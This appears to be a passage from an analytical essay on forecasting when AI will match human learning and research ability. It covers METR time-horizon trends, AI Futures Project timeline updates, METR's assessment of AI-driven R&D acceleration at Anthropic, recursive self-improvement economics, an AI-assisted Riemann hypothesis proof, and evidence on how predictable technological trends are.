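An error in the starting point matters much less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon in March was 8 hours, every date is later by one doubling, or between three and six and a half months. Using a doubling time of 196 days instead of 89 delays the date for year-long tasks by about two years. Kwa, West and colleagues came to the same conclusion about their own extrapolation. METR's change of tasks in January would by itself bring the date for year-long tasks forward by four or five months, although the models were the same.

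Requiring more reliability also delays the date. Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as four hours, two doublings below 16 hours. If the 80% trend has the same slope, as METR has found it roughly does, every wait in the table would be six to thirteen months longer.

### From a trend to an automated coder

To predict a milestone's date from a chart of task lengths, forecasters must decide which length the milestone requires. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has made the most detailed attempt at this. Its milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

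In the group's model, the user chooses the horizon that an automated coder would need and how quickly horizons grow as effective compute increases. These choices determine how much effective compute the milestone requires. The model then projects when a company will have that much, given growth in computing power, better methods and help from AI itself. The approach resembles Cotra's, but it derives the requirement from the performance of existing models instead of from estimates of the brain's computation.

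*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes which inputs changed the April forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a rough calculation that starts from a four-hour horizon, the lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, and his shorter doubling time saves more than a year over the remaining nine.

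A third choice, whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks, matters even more, and the data hardly constrain it. Some people expect each doubling to come sooner than the last. At a constant four months, nine doublings take three years. If each one takes 10% less time than the one before, they take only about two, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. An infinite horizon would mean that a task's length no longer stops the model. People can finish projects of almost any length by breaking them up, keeping notes and learning as they go, and a model that could do the same might have no limit that this kind of test would detect.

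In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed these in August as "huge weaknesses" of the method. They were unsure what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, so they added two other ways to set the requirement.

The one they prefer uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster a company's programmers work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. In their simplified version, the wait is

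d × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the formula puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028. Changing one input at a time has the following effects.

| Input changed | Arrival |
|---|---|
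| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 8 months | June 2029 |

The forecast depends little on how much uplift is needed, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons. But present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 estimated 4 on average. The doubling time also depends heavily on such surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That would mean a doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five, partly because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date and partly because he deferred to colleagues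 who thought progress was slower.

The survey answers should be discounted heavily. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October some Anthropic employees estimated that a new model let them work up to 12 times faster, and that METR considered such answers very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a company speeds up less than one person's work does.

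The other new method uses revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was still growing that fast after passing $10 billion. If that continued, it would pass $1 trillion two years later. A forecaster has to decide how much revenue would correspond to an automated coder, then extend the trend to that amount. Customers pay for work they find useful, so this method avoids relying on artificial test tasks. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly businesses change their habits. Sutskever expects companies to earn enormous sums even if current methods stall, so on his view revenue could rise for years without progress toward an AI that learns like a human.

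All three methods gave quite similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would count for more if the methods were independent, but the same people chose the inputs for each, and all three rely on the same projection of effective compute. The overall forecasts in August assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
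|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland and Halstead, two of the three people who run the best-known trend model, both put the late end of their range more than 50 times as far away as the early end. The equivalent ratio for a single discovery with a known hazard rate is 22. Their ranges therefore allow a substantial chance that the trend will fail, which their medians alone don't show.

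### Skill on the first day

Someone who thinks progress depends on new ideas can accept every point on METR's chart and still deny that the trend leads to an AI that learns like a human. METR designs its tasks to need no background knowledge of a project. It compares models with a new hire or a freelance contractor, and says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. So the trend shows how well models would do on their first day in a job, but not how much better they would be after six months, which is what Sutskever and Patel are asking.

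METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, partly because METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. Its list of the tasks' unrealistic features comes from METR itself. A program scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

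These points weaken the link between a time horizon and a real job, but they don't show that the trend is specific to tidy programming tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, though the horizons had very different lengths. If messy work has a shorter horizon that doubles at the same rate, forecasts for it should simply be later.

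Data from inside AI companies allow a partial check of benchmark trends. Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that the horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If the gap stayed at 33 times, real research would lag the benchmarks by only about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam argues, however, that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would predict if extrapolated. If that continues, progress on real research follows a slower trend than progress on benchmarks. But the data cover only a few months, and staff probably give models harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

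Much of the gap may come from how well the people being timed knew the work. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam reports estimates that someone who knows the field can be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher sixteen minutes might then take one of METR's contractors more than two and a half hours, which would leave a gap of only about three times. That makes METR's measurements look better, but it also supports Sutskever's view. Researchers are faster than contractors largely because they have learned the work, and a model that doesn't learn on the job can't catch up the same way.

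Very long tasks might end up measuring this kind of learning. A person who works on an unfamiliar project for a month spends much of that time learning how it works. METR excludes work that people could split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals another fault. If models reach year-long horizons on such tasks, they must be learning during the task, already know what people would have to learn, or be able to look everything up. Only the first would be evidence of a human-like learner, and we couldn't tell from a success rate which explanation was right.

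AI still does poorly on direct tests of the missing ability. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports results from a complex board game that suggest AI struggles to learn from experience. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met the organization's standard for an employee.

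### If the growth of computing power slows

Even on the benchmark's own tasks, a trend depends on whatever has been driving it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked what would happen to time horizons if companies increased their computing power more slowly.

They assumed that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute, and that better methods come from experiments, which also need computing power. Ideas may get harder to find as the field advances. If the amount of computing for training and the amount for experiments grow at similar rates, then

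growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute.

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same, and r is the percentage by which methods eventually improve when compute for experiments rises by 1%. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the authors treated the ratio between these rates as constant. Under that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

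To test part of this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose methods were nearly the same across sizes. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute would give a horizon nearly three times as long. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, with some sign of levelling off at the top.

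They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. Under these projections, models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than if the simple trend continued. More demanding targets are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen in the slow period. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer still, and 50% reliability on week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

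The dates in the study already look too late. Its simple trend assumed that the length of tasks models can complete would double every seven months from 2025, but models have improved faster. Starting from 16-hour tasks in March 2026, models would reach month-long tasks by January 2028 even at the slowest rate in the table above. That is about when the slowdown is due to begin. Year-long tasks at high reliability are further away, so a slowdown could still delay them by years.

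The study also assumes that only computing power limits the search for better methods, which it calls contestable. This assumption rules out a runaway process in which AI systems do the research and improve AI without more hardware. When the study also accounted for human researchers, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of horizons by about 45%. However, that calculation kept the number of human researchers growing at its recent pace and did not include research done by AI.

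Recent events give some reason to doubt that progress is strictly tied to compute. According to Infobae, METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the near-doubling of Anthropic's pace. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

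Shifting compute toward reinforcement learning within the training budget could also have produced a temporary burst of progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January revision, argues that the trend will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. If a company raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training compute, that stage gets 50 times as much compute with no increase in the total. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, so a trend line fitted during the burst will be too steep.

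### Walls that models have already passed

Defenders of trends reply that models kept improving despite many predictions that progress would stop. Critics have often forecast too little progress, even when they knew the data well. In mid-January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, a METR researcher predicted how far AI would advance in software engineering that year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the researcher wrote that the forecasts already felt "much too conservative" by the following month.

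This record is good evidence against a sudden stop next year. It is weaker evidence about the next decade, because growth that will eventually level off can look the same as growth that won't. METR doesn't fit a curve with a ceiling, partly because it has seen no slowdown and partly because small changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity also means the data can't rule out a ceiling.

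Progress nearly stopped after GPT-4, but the slowdown was temporary. In early 2024 it was reasonable to say that pre-training alone was running into trouble, since models without reasoning continued to improve slowly. Reasoning models then made progress faster than it had been before the slowdown. Trend forecasters can fairly point out that progress resumed without their having to predict how. But it took a new idea, as someone who thinks progress depends on new ideas would expect.

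The reliability of the trend line therefore depends on how many new ideas contribute to it. If progress comes from dozens of small improvements each year, its rate should stay fairly steady. If it depends on an idea as important as reasoning models about every three years, and such ideas arrive at random, there is a 37% chance that none will arrive in the next three years. Scores might then flatten without any warning in the earlier data.

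## The view that AI systems will supply the missing ideas

If progress needs a large new idea every few years, forecasts depend heavily on how long the next one will take to find. Some forecasters expect it soon because they think AI systems will do most of the searching. These forecasters can accept everything Sutskever believes about today's models, including that the models learn badly and that more computing power won't fix this, and still expect a human-like learner within a few years.

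On this view, forecasters shouldn't measure the time until a discovery in years of human research, because AI systems may do the research faster. Someone who hears that a discovery is "5 to 20 years" away probably imagines 5 to 20 years of work at the field's usual pace. If AI systems can do ten years of that work in one, a discovery that was ten years away could arrive next year. A forecaster would then need to know both how much research remains and how quickly the field will get through it.

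AI systems that learn badly might still discover how to learn well, though expecting this may seem circular. Inventors often build things that can do what they themselves can't, and a model that needs far more practice than a person might still be able to run experiments continuously. The view fails only if finding the missing principle requires the ability that the models lack.

### How faster research shortens the wait

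The research speed-up, S, is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI help than it would without it. For one discovery with a constant hazard rate λ, the speed-up multiplies the rate. The chance that somebody has made the discovery by time t becomes

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λW(t)), where W(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) du.

W(t) is the number of years the field would have needed to do the same research without the speed-up. The median date comes when W(t) equals the median wait at the old pace.

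If a discovery has a median wait of 10 years at today's research speed, doubling the speed cuts the median to 5 years. If the speed starts at today's level and doubles every year, the research done by year t, measured in years of work at today's speed, is W(t) = (2^t − 1)/ln 2. This reaches 10 after about 3 years, which is the new median. The field does 1.4 years' worth of research in the first year, 2.9 in the second and 5.8 in the third.

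The table gives the median wait, in years, for discoveries of different difficulty.

| Research speed | 10 years at today's speed | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, at twice today's | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| Doubles every two years | 4.3 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Doubles every year | 3.0 | 4.4 | 6.1 |

If research speed doubles every year, making the discovery ten times harder adds only about three years, so people who expect such growth worry little about how many ideas are missing. Yearly doubling also narrows the range of likely dates. If the median is 10 years without a speed-up, the central 80% of the distribution runs from 1.5 to 33 years, and yearly doubling shrinks that range to between 1.0 and 4.6 years.

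These waits are too short if some of the work can't be hurried. Training runs take months, and anyone who wants to know whether a system is still improving after half a year in a job may have to wait half a year. If 30% of a ten-year wait consists of such work, the total is

10 × (0.3 + 0.7/S) years.

Doubling the speed then cuts the wait to 6.5 years instead of 5, a tenfold speed-up cuts it to 3.7, and no speed-up can bring it below 3. If speed doubles every year but the slow part, training and testing a large system, comes at the end, the wait is about 5.5 years. Nobody has measured what share of the remaining work cannot be sped up, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could make that share larger.

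### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of the present speed-up is a report METR released on 5 November 2026, which The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* lists as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Tom Cunningham, Nate Rush, Parker Whitfill and Hjalmar Wijk wrote the report, for which they spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and conducted about 15 interviews with key staff.

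Mowshowitz quotes their conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% of it.

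The main public measurement comes from Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The recent rate is based on only a year of data, and several of the models used to calculate it are unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three internal models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. The internal models rule out that explanation, but outsiders can't test them.

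Faster progress can also have causes other than AI help. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of ability, found strong evidence of it in three, and attributed it to reasoning models, which people invented. METR thought that causes other than AI, though not faster growth in training compute, probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

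METR also listed reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The list appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The estimate could be too high because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like a doubling, and because the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, and because the index had sometimes understated how much models' real-world usefulness was improving.

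Readers can't weigh these possibilities for themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's full report, which is about 100 pages long. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this material was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff disagreed about it.

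Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had a motive to make its progress look impressive. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. The researchers weren't fully independent either, since one of them received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, according to Mother Jones. METR's staff were surprised by the result because they had not expected much acceleration, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain it, though they could have misread ambiguous data.

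OpenAI published a study on 18 November that Mother Jones describes as having richer data and a much more modest conclusion. On a measure similar to the one METR used, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, even though many of its employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. Anthropic may be further ahead in using AI for research, or its doubling may be partly due to circumstances that OpenAI doesn't share. Either way, a factor of two isn't a safe assumption for the whole field.

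### Why twelve times faster becomes two

The 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic employees reported in October was far higher than METR's estimate, and twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Even if the employees were right about their own work, the company wouldn't be progressing 12 times as fast, because when one stage of a project becomes much quicker, the next slowest stage soon limits the overall pace.

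People also use their extra speed on less valuable work. In a METR (2026) survey about AI tools, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but respondents thought the value of their work had risen by only 1.4 to 2 times. They estimated the rise at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. By these estimates, the gain is growing steadily but not doubling every year.

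Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much coding agents had raised researchers' output from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. The company reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of individual researchers, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

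In a simple economic model, research output is C^s × O^(1−s), where C is the amount of code, O is the amount of all other work and s is the importance of code. If s is one third and O stays the same, eight times as much code only doubles the output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If s is one half, output rises to 2.8 times its original level. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions. Code written by AI is also often longer than it needs to be.

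Even doubling every researcher's output wouldn't double the pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power and on how much harder the next improvement is to find. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up of labour strictly, as a gain worth as much to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. Its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were already that useful, but would radically shorten his timelines if they were.

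### The forecasts that followed

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That agrees with a simple calculation, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the ends of METR's range.

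Their milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November they all thought it would probably happen in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slowed development by much. On the same condition, they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI systems able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

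They reached these dates in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI systems' research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit of each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
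| Run the group's full model, keeping only histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last result depends on discarding most of the model's simulated histories. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of them had a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. Keeping only the few that match reality is the right procedure if the model is sound. But when the real outcome was so unlikely under the model, the model may have a flaw, and the remaining histories will share it. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but couldn't reach a firm answer. They also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

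In the median surviving history, AI systems already had the research judgement of an ordinary human researcher by September 2026, which people can check. The other methods don't need that assumption, but several of them extend trends that are only a year or so old.

Lifland and colleagues also tried assuming that the speed-up had been 1.2 in May, and got later dates than the February 2027 median. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is equivalent to doubling about once a year, the pace in the bottom row of the first table. But there are only two data points, both uncertain, so this could as easily be a one-time rise.

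Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had slowed down.

Paul Christiano gave another prominent forecast that month. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, and he led safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one in three chance that, if nothing slows development, companies could within a year have superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. He is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke only for himself.

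Christiano's reasoning resembles Patel's. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he expects AI to start automating AI research as it has already automated mathematics, and probably to bring much faster gains within a year or two. He gives superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within the year. This is easy to misread as a prediction that it will arrive in 2027, but the forecast fits a median of two years about as well as one of five.

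None of these forecasts gives a date for finding Sutskever's missing principle. A superhuman AI researcher might find it in a month, or make great progress without it. Even an AI that could do all white-collar work would not necessarily learn the way humans do.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

A constant twofold speed-up and one that doubles every year have very different effects on when a hard discovery arrives, as the first table shows. The speed-up will keep doubling only if better AI accelerates research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further improvements.

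Suppose that AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, and that every doubling of total research effort to date produces r doublings in the systems' efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but systems that are twice as efficient do the research twice as fast. So each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 1.5, each takes about 21% less time and progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer and the acceleration dies out, even though AI does all the work. People still do part of the research today, which weakens the feedback further.

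Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the Anthropic study, had already introduced a paper on this problem in July, in a METR post titled "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement". The paper models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that it was not yet self-sustaining. This is compatible with research at Anthropic having doubled in speed, since AI can speed up research without making each improvement arrive sooner than the last.

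METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it said it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information came in. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of these possible bottlenecks.

Ramez Naam argues that progress on real research at OpenAI is falling behind progress on benchmarks, which suggests that the feedback from better models to faster AI research is weak. That feedback depends on how useful models are for real research. If their usefulness grows slowly, rapid gains on tests will do little to speed up the next round of progress. Naam's few months of data don't refute METR's estimate, but they are a good reason not to assume that a second doubling will soon follow the first.

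### Ideas or faster execution

Even a large speed-up may not apply to the discovery that Sutskever is waiting for. AI systems write code, run experiments and tidy up results, which helps researchers test ideas they already have. If nobody has thought of the right idea, testing the wrong ones ten times faster helps only as far as the failures help researchers find it.

METR's findings are mostly about practical help of this kind. Anthropic's staff told its researchers that AI sped up their work mainly by assisting them, though there were signs that AI systems working alone would soon contribute more. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish summarized METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

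Kirgis and colleagues tested independent work more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and companies have released better models since July. Still, the results are what one would expect if agents had become better at carrying out research than at judging what makes it good.

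The strongest evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

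The next day, the Mathlib Initiative, which helps maintain Lean's library of mathematics, and the organization that develops Lean certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent checking programs on 17 million lines of code. Their certificate covers the original hypothesis but doesn't mention a more general version that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

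Computers can check that the proof is valid, but the only source so far on who came up with its ideas is Alpöge's own account, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). He says he steered the work towards the right setting and Claude then supplied the decisive step. Decades ago, mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis for mathematical objects called function fields, using a notion of multiplicity that is hard to find among the whole numbers. He says Claude built a substitute for it out of a long chain of constructions known as theta lifts.

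If that is accurate, Claude found a replacement for the missing part of a famous argument in about six weeks of work with one mathematician, rather than just carrying out someone else's plan. But experts can't yet say whether the step is a new concept or a very long construction from familiar ones. James Maynard, a leading number theorist at Oxford, was "super excited" by the result but said that no human fully understands it yet, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, so that may change soon.

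OpenAI's earlier result on the equations of fluid motion is less certain. In late November, mathematicians said the proof appeared correct but nobody had fully vetted it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The effort cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems, according to figures from The Guardian cited in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. That sounds more like a huge search than a single insight, but a company could also pay for a huge search to find a better learning method.

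The Riemann proof makes it hard to argue that AI systems can only carry out human ideas. It is weaker evidence that they can choose which ideas to pursue, because Riemann posed the problem and Alpöge picked the setting.

### From a proof to a principle of learning

Unlike the search for a principle of learning, the search for a proof has an exact target. It also gets much better feedback. The proof checker Lean can reject a faulty step almost immediately and with little computation, so a model can make millions of attempts and keep only the sound ones. To test an idea about learning, researchers have to train something with it and interpret noisy results. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and an idea that fails may only have needed a different implementation. A search in 2006 that kept only ideas that worked immediately would have discarded deep networks.

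Alpöge and Claude were also guided by the proof for function fields, which showed what a complete argument could look like and which part they had to replace. AI researchers know from the human brain that better learning is possible, but nobody understands how the brain learns well enough to see which part is missing from a language model.

In another way, learning is the easier problem. A proof with one gap isn't a proof, but a method that made up half the difference between how well models and people learn would be extremely valuable and would give researchers something to build on. This supports Patel's argument that AI research suits AI systems better than mathematics does, at least when a score can show that a change is an improvement.

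Sutskever's remark about copies of himself raises a further difficulty, because the formula for the speed-up assumes that doubling the amount of research doubles the chance of a discovery. If thousands of copies of one model pursue the same few ideas, they will duplicate much of each other's work. Human researchers follow fashions too, but they have different teachers and distrust different theories, and companies might have to work hard to give their models that kind of variety.

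A forecaster can account for these doubts without deciding whether AI systems are capable of insight. Suppose again that the discovery has a median wait of 10 years at today's speed. In the first case, AI doubles the speed of the search every year. In the second, AI speeds up everything except this discovery. The table shows how the forecast changes with the probability of the first case.

| Probability that the speed-up applies | Median wait | 90% chance by |
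|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 23 years |
| 20% | 6.8 years | 30 years |

Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will speed up this search should have a median estimate of about four years for the discovery, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 23 years.

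## Whether breakthroughs are harder to forecast than trends

Extending a trend seems easier than predicting a discovery, because forecasters can plot past data and continue the line, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. Forecasters who extend trends have also revised their dates by years at a time. Past forecasts for AI and other technologies give some idea of how far each kind of forecast tends to miss.

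### How far ahead a steady trend is useful

The most careful test of trends outside AI is Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they chose a past year, calculated the average rate of decline over the previous five yearly changes, extended it up to 20 years ahead, and compared the result with actual costs. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave them 6,391 forecasts.

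In their model, costs fall by a constant percentage on average, but a lucky or unlucky year changes the level from which the next year starts. If a forecaster uses m yearly changes to predict τ years ahead, the average squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m.

The τ term comes from random yearly variation, which accumulates over time. The τ²/m term comes from small errors in the estimated slope, which matter more the further ahead the forecast goes. When the slope is estimated from five yearly changes, a typical error 20 years ahead is about nine times as large as one a year ahead. The real errors grew at about this rate, but they were larger at every horizon because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond adjusted the formula to account for these runs.

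The adjusted formula allows a direct comparison between a trend and a discovery. The table compares three events, each with a median wait of 10 years. The transistor and solar rows are rough calculations from Farmer and Lafond's estimates, and the last row is the single discovery at a known, constant rate discussed earlier.

| Event | Central 80%, in years | Ratio of 90th to 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
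| Transistors fall to 1/150 of their starting price | 7.5 to 13.6 | 1.8 |
| Solar panels fall to 37% of their starting price | 4.4 to 30 | 6.7 |
| Someone makes a single discovery | 1.5 to 33 | 22 |

It is much harder to forecast when a discovery will happen than when transistors will reach a given price. Solar panel prices fell by about 10% a year with a lot of variation, so the latest plausible date for reaching a given price is almost as hard to estimate as the latest plausible date for a discovery. The main difference is in the earliest plausible date, because somebody could make a discovery next year, whereas the price of solar panels is very unlikely to fall by nearly two thirds in a year. Even a noisy trend is therefore useful for ruling out very early dates.

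Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also varied more from year to year, roughly in proportion. AI's rapid improvement therefore doesn't mean that its progress is as predictable as that of transistors.

The study also makes trends look easier to forecast than they are, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly become cheaper. One was nuclear power, whose costs rose, and someone forecasting in 1960 would not have known to leave it out. Every series also starts after the technology already existed, so the results show how well a trend continues once it exists but can't show whether anyone could have predicted the invention.

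Knowing more about what drives a trend does not always improve forecasts much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested forecasts of technology costs based on cumulative production, on the theory that manufacturers cut costs as they gain experience. These forecasts were only slightly better than those based on time alone, and when one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. If AI is similar, a forecaster who tracks computing power may not do much better than one who extrapolates from past results.

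### How often progress jumps

Farmer and Lafond kept sudden changes of trend in their data and found that these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. AI Impacts searched specifically for such changes in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), which measures the size of a jump as the number of years by which a result arrives early. For example, if a record that has been rising by two units a year gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

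The group examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps that each equalled at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Many of these came from records too patchy to show what the earlier trend had been. Only 20 clearly departed from the earlier trend, and 14 of those equalled more than a century of progress. Those 14 came from ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the building of an Egyptian pyramid.

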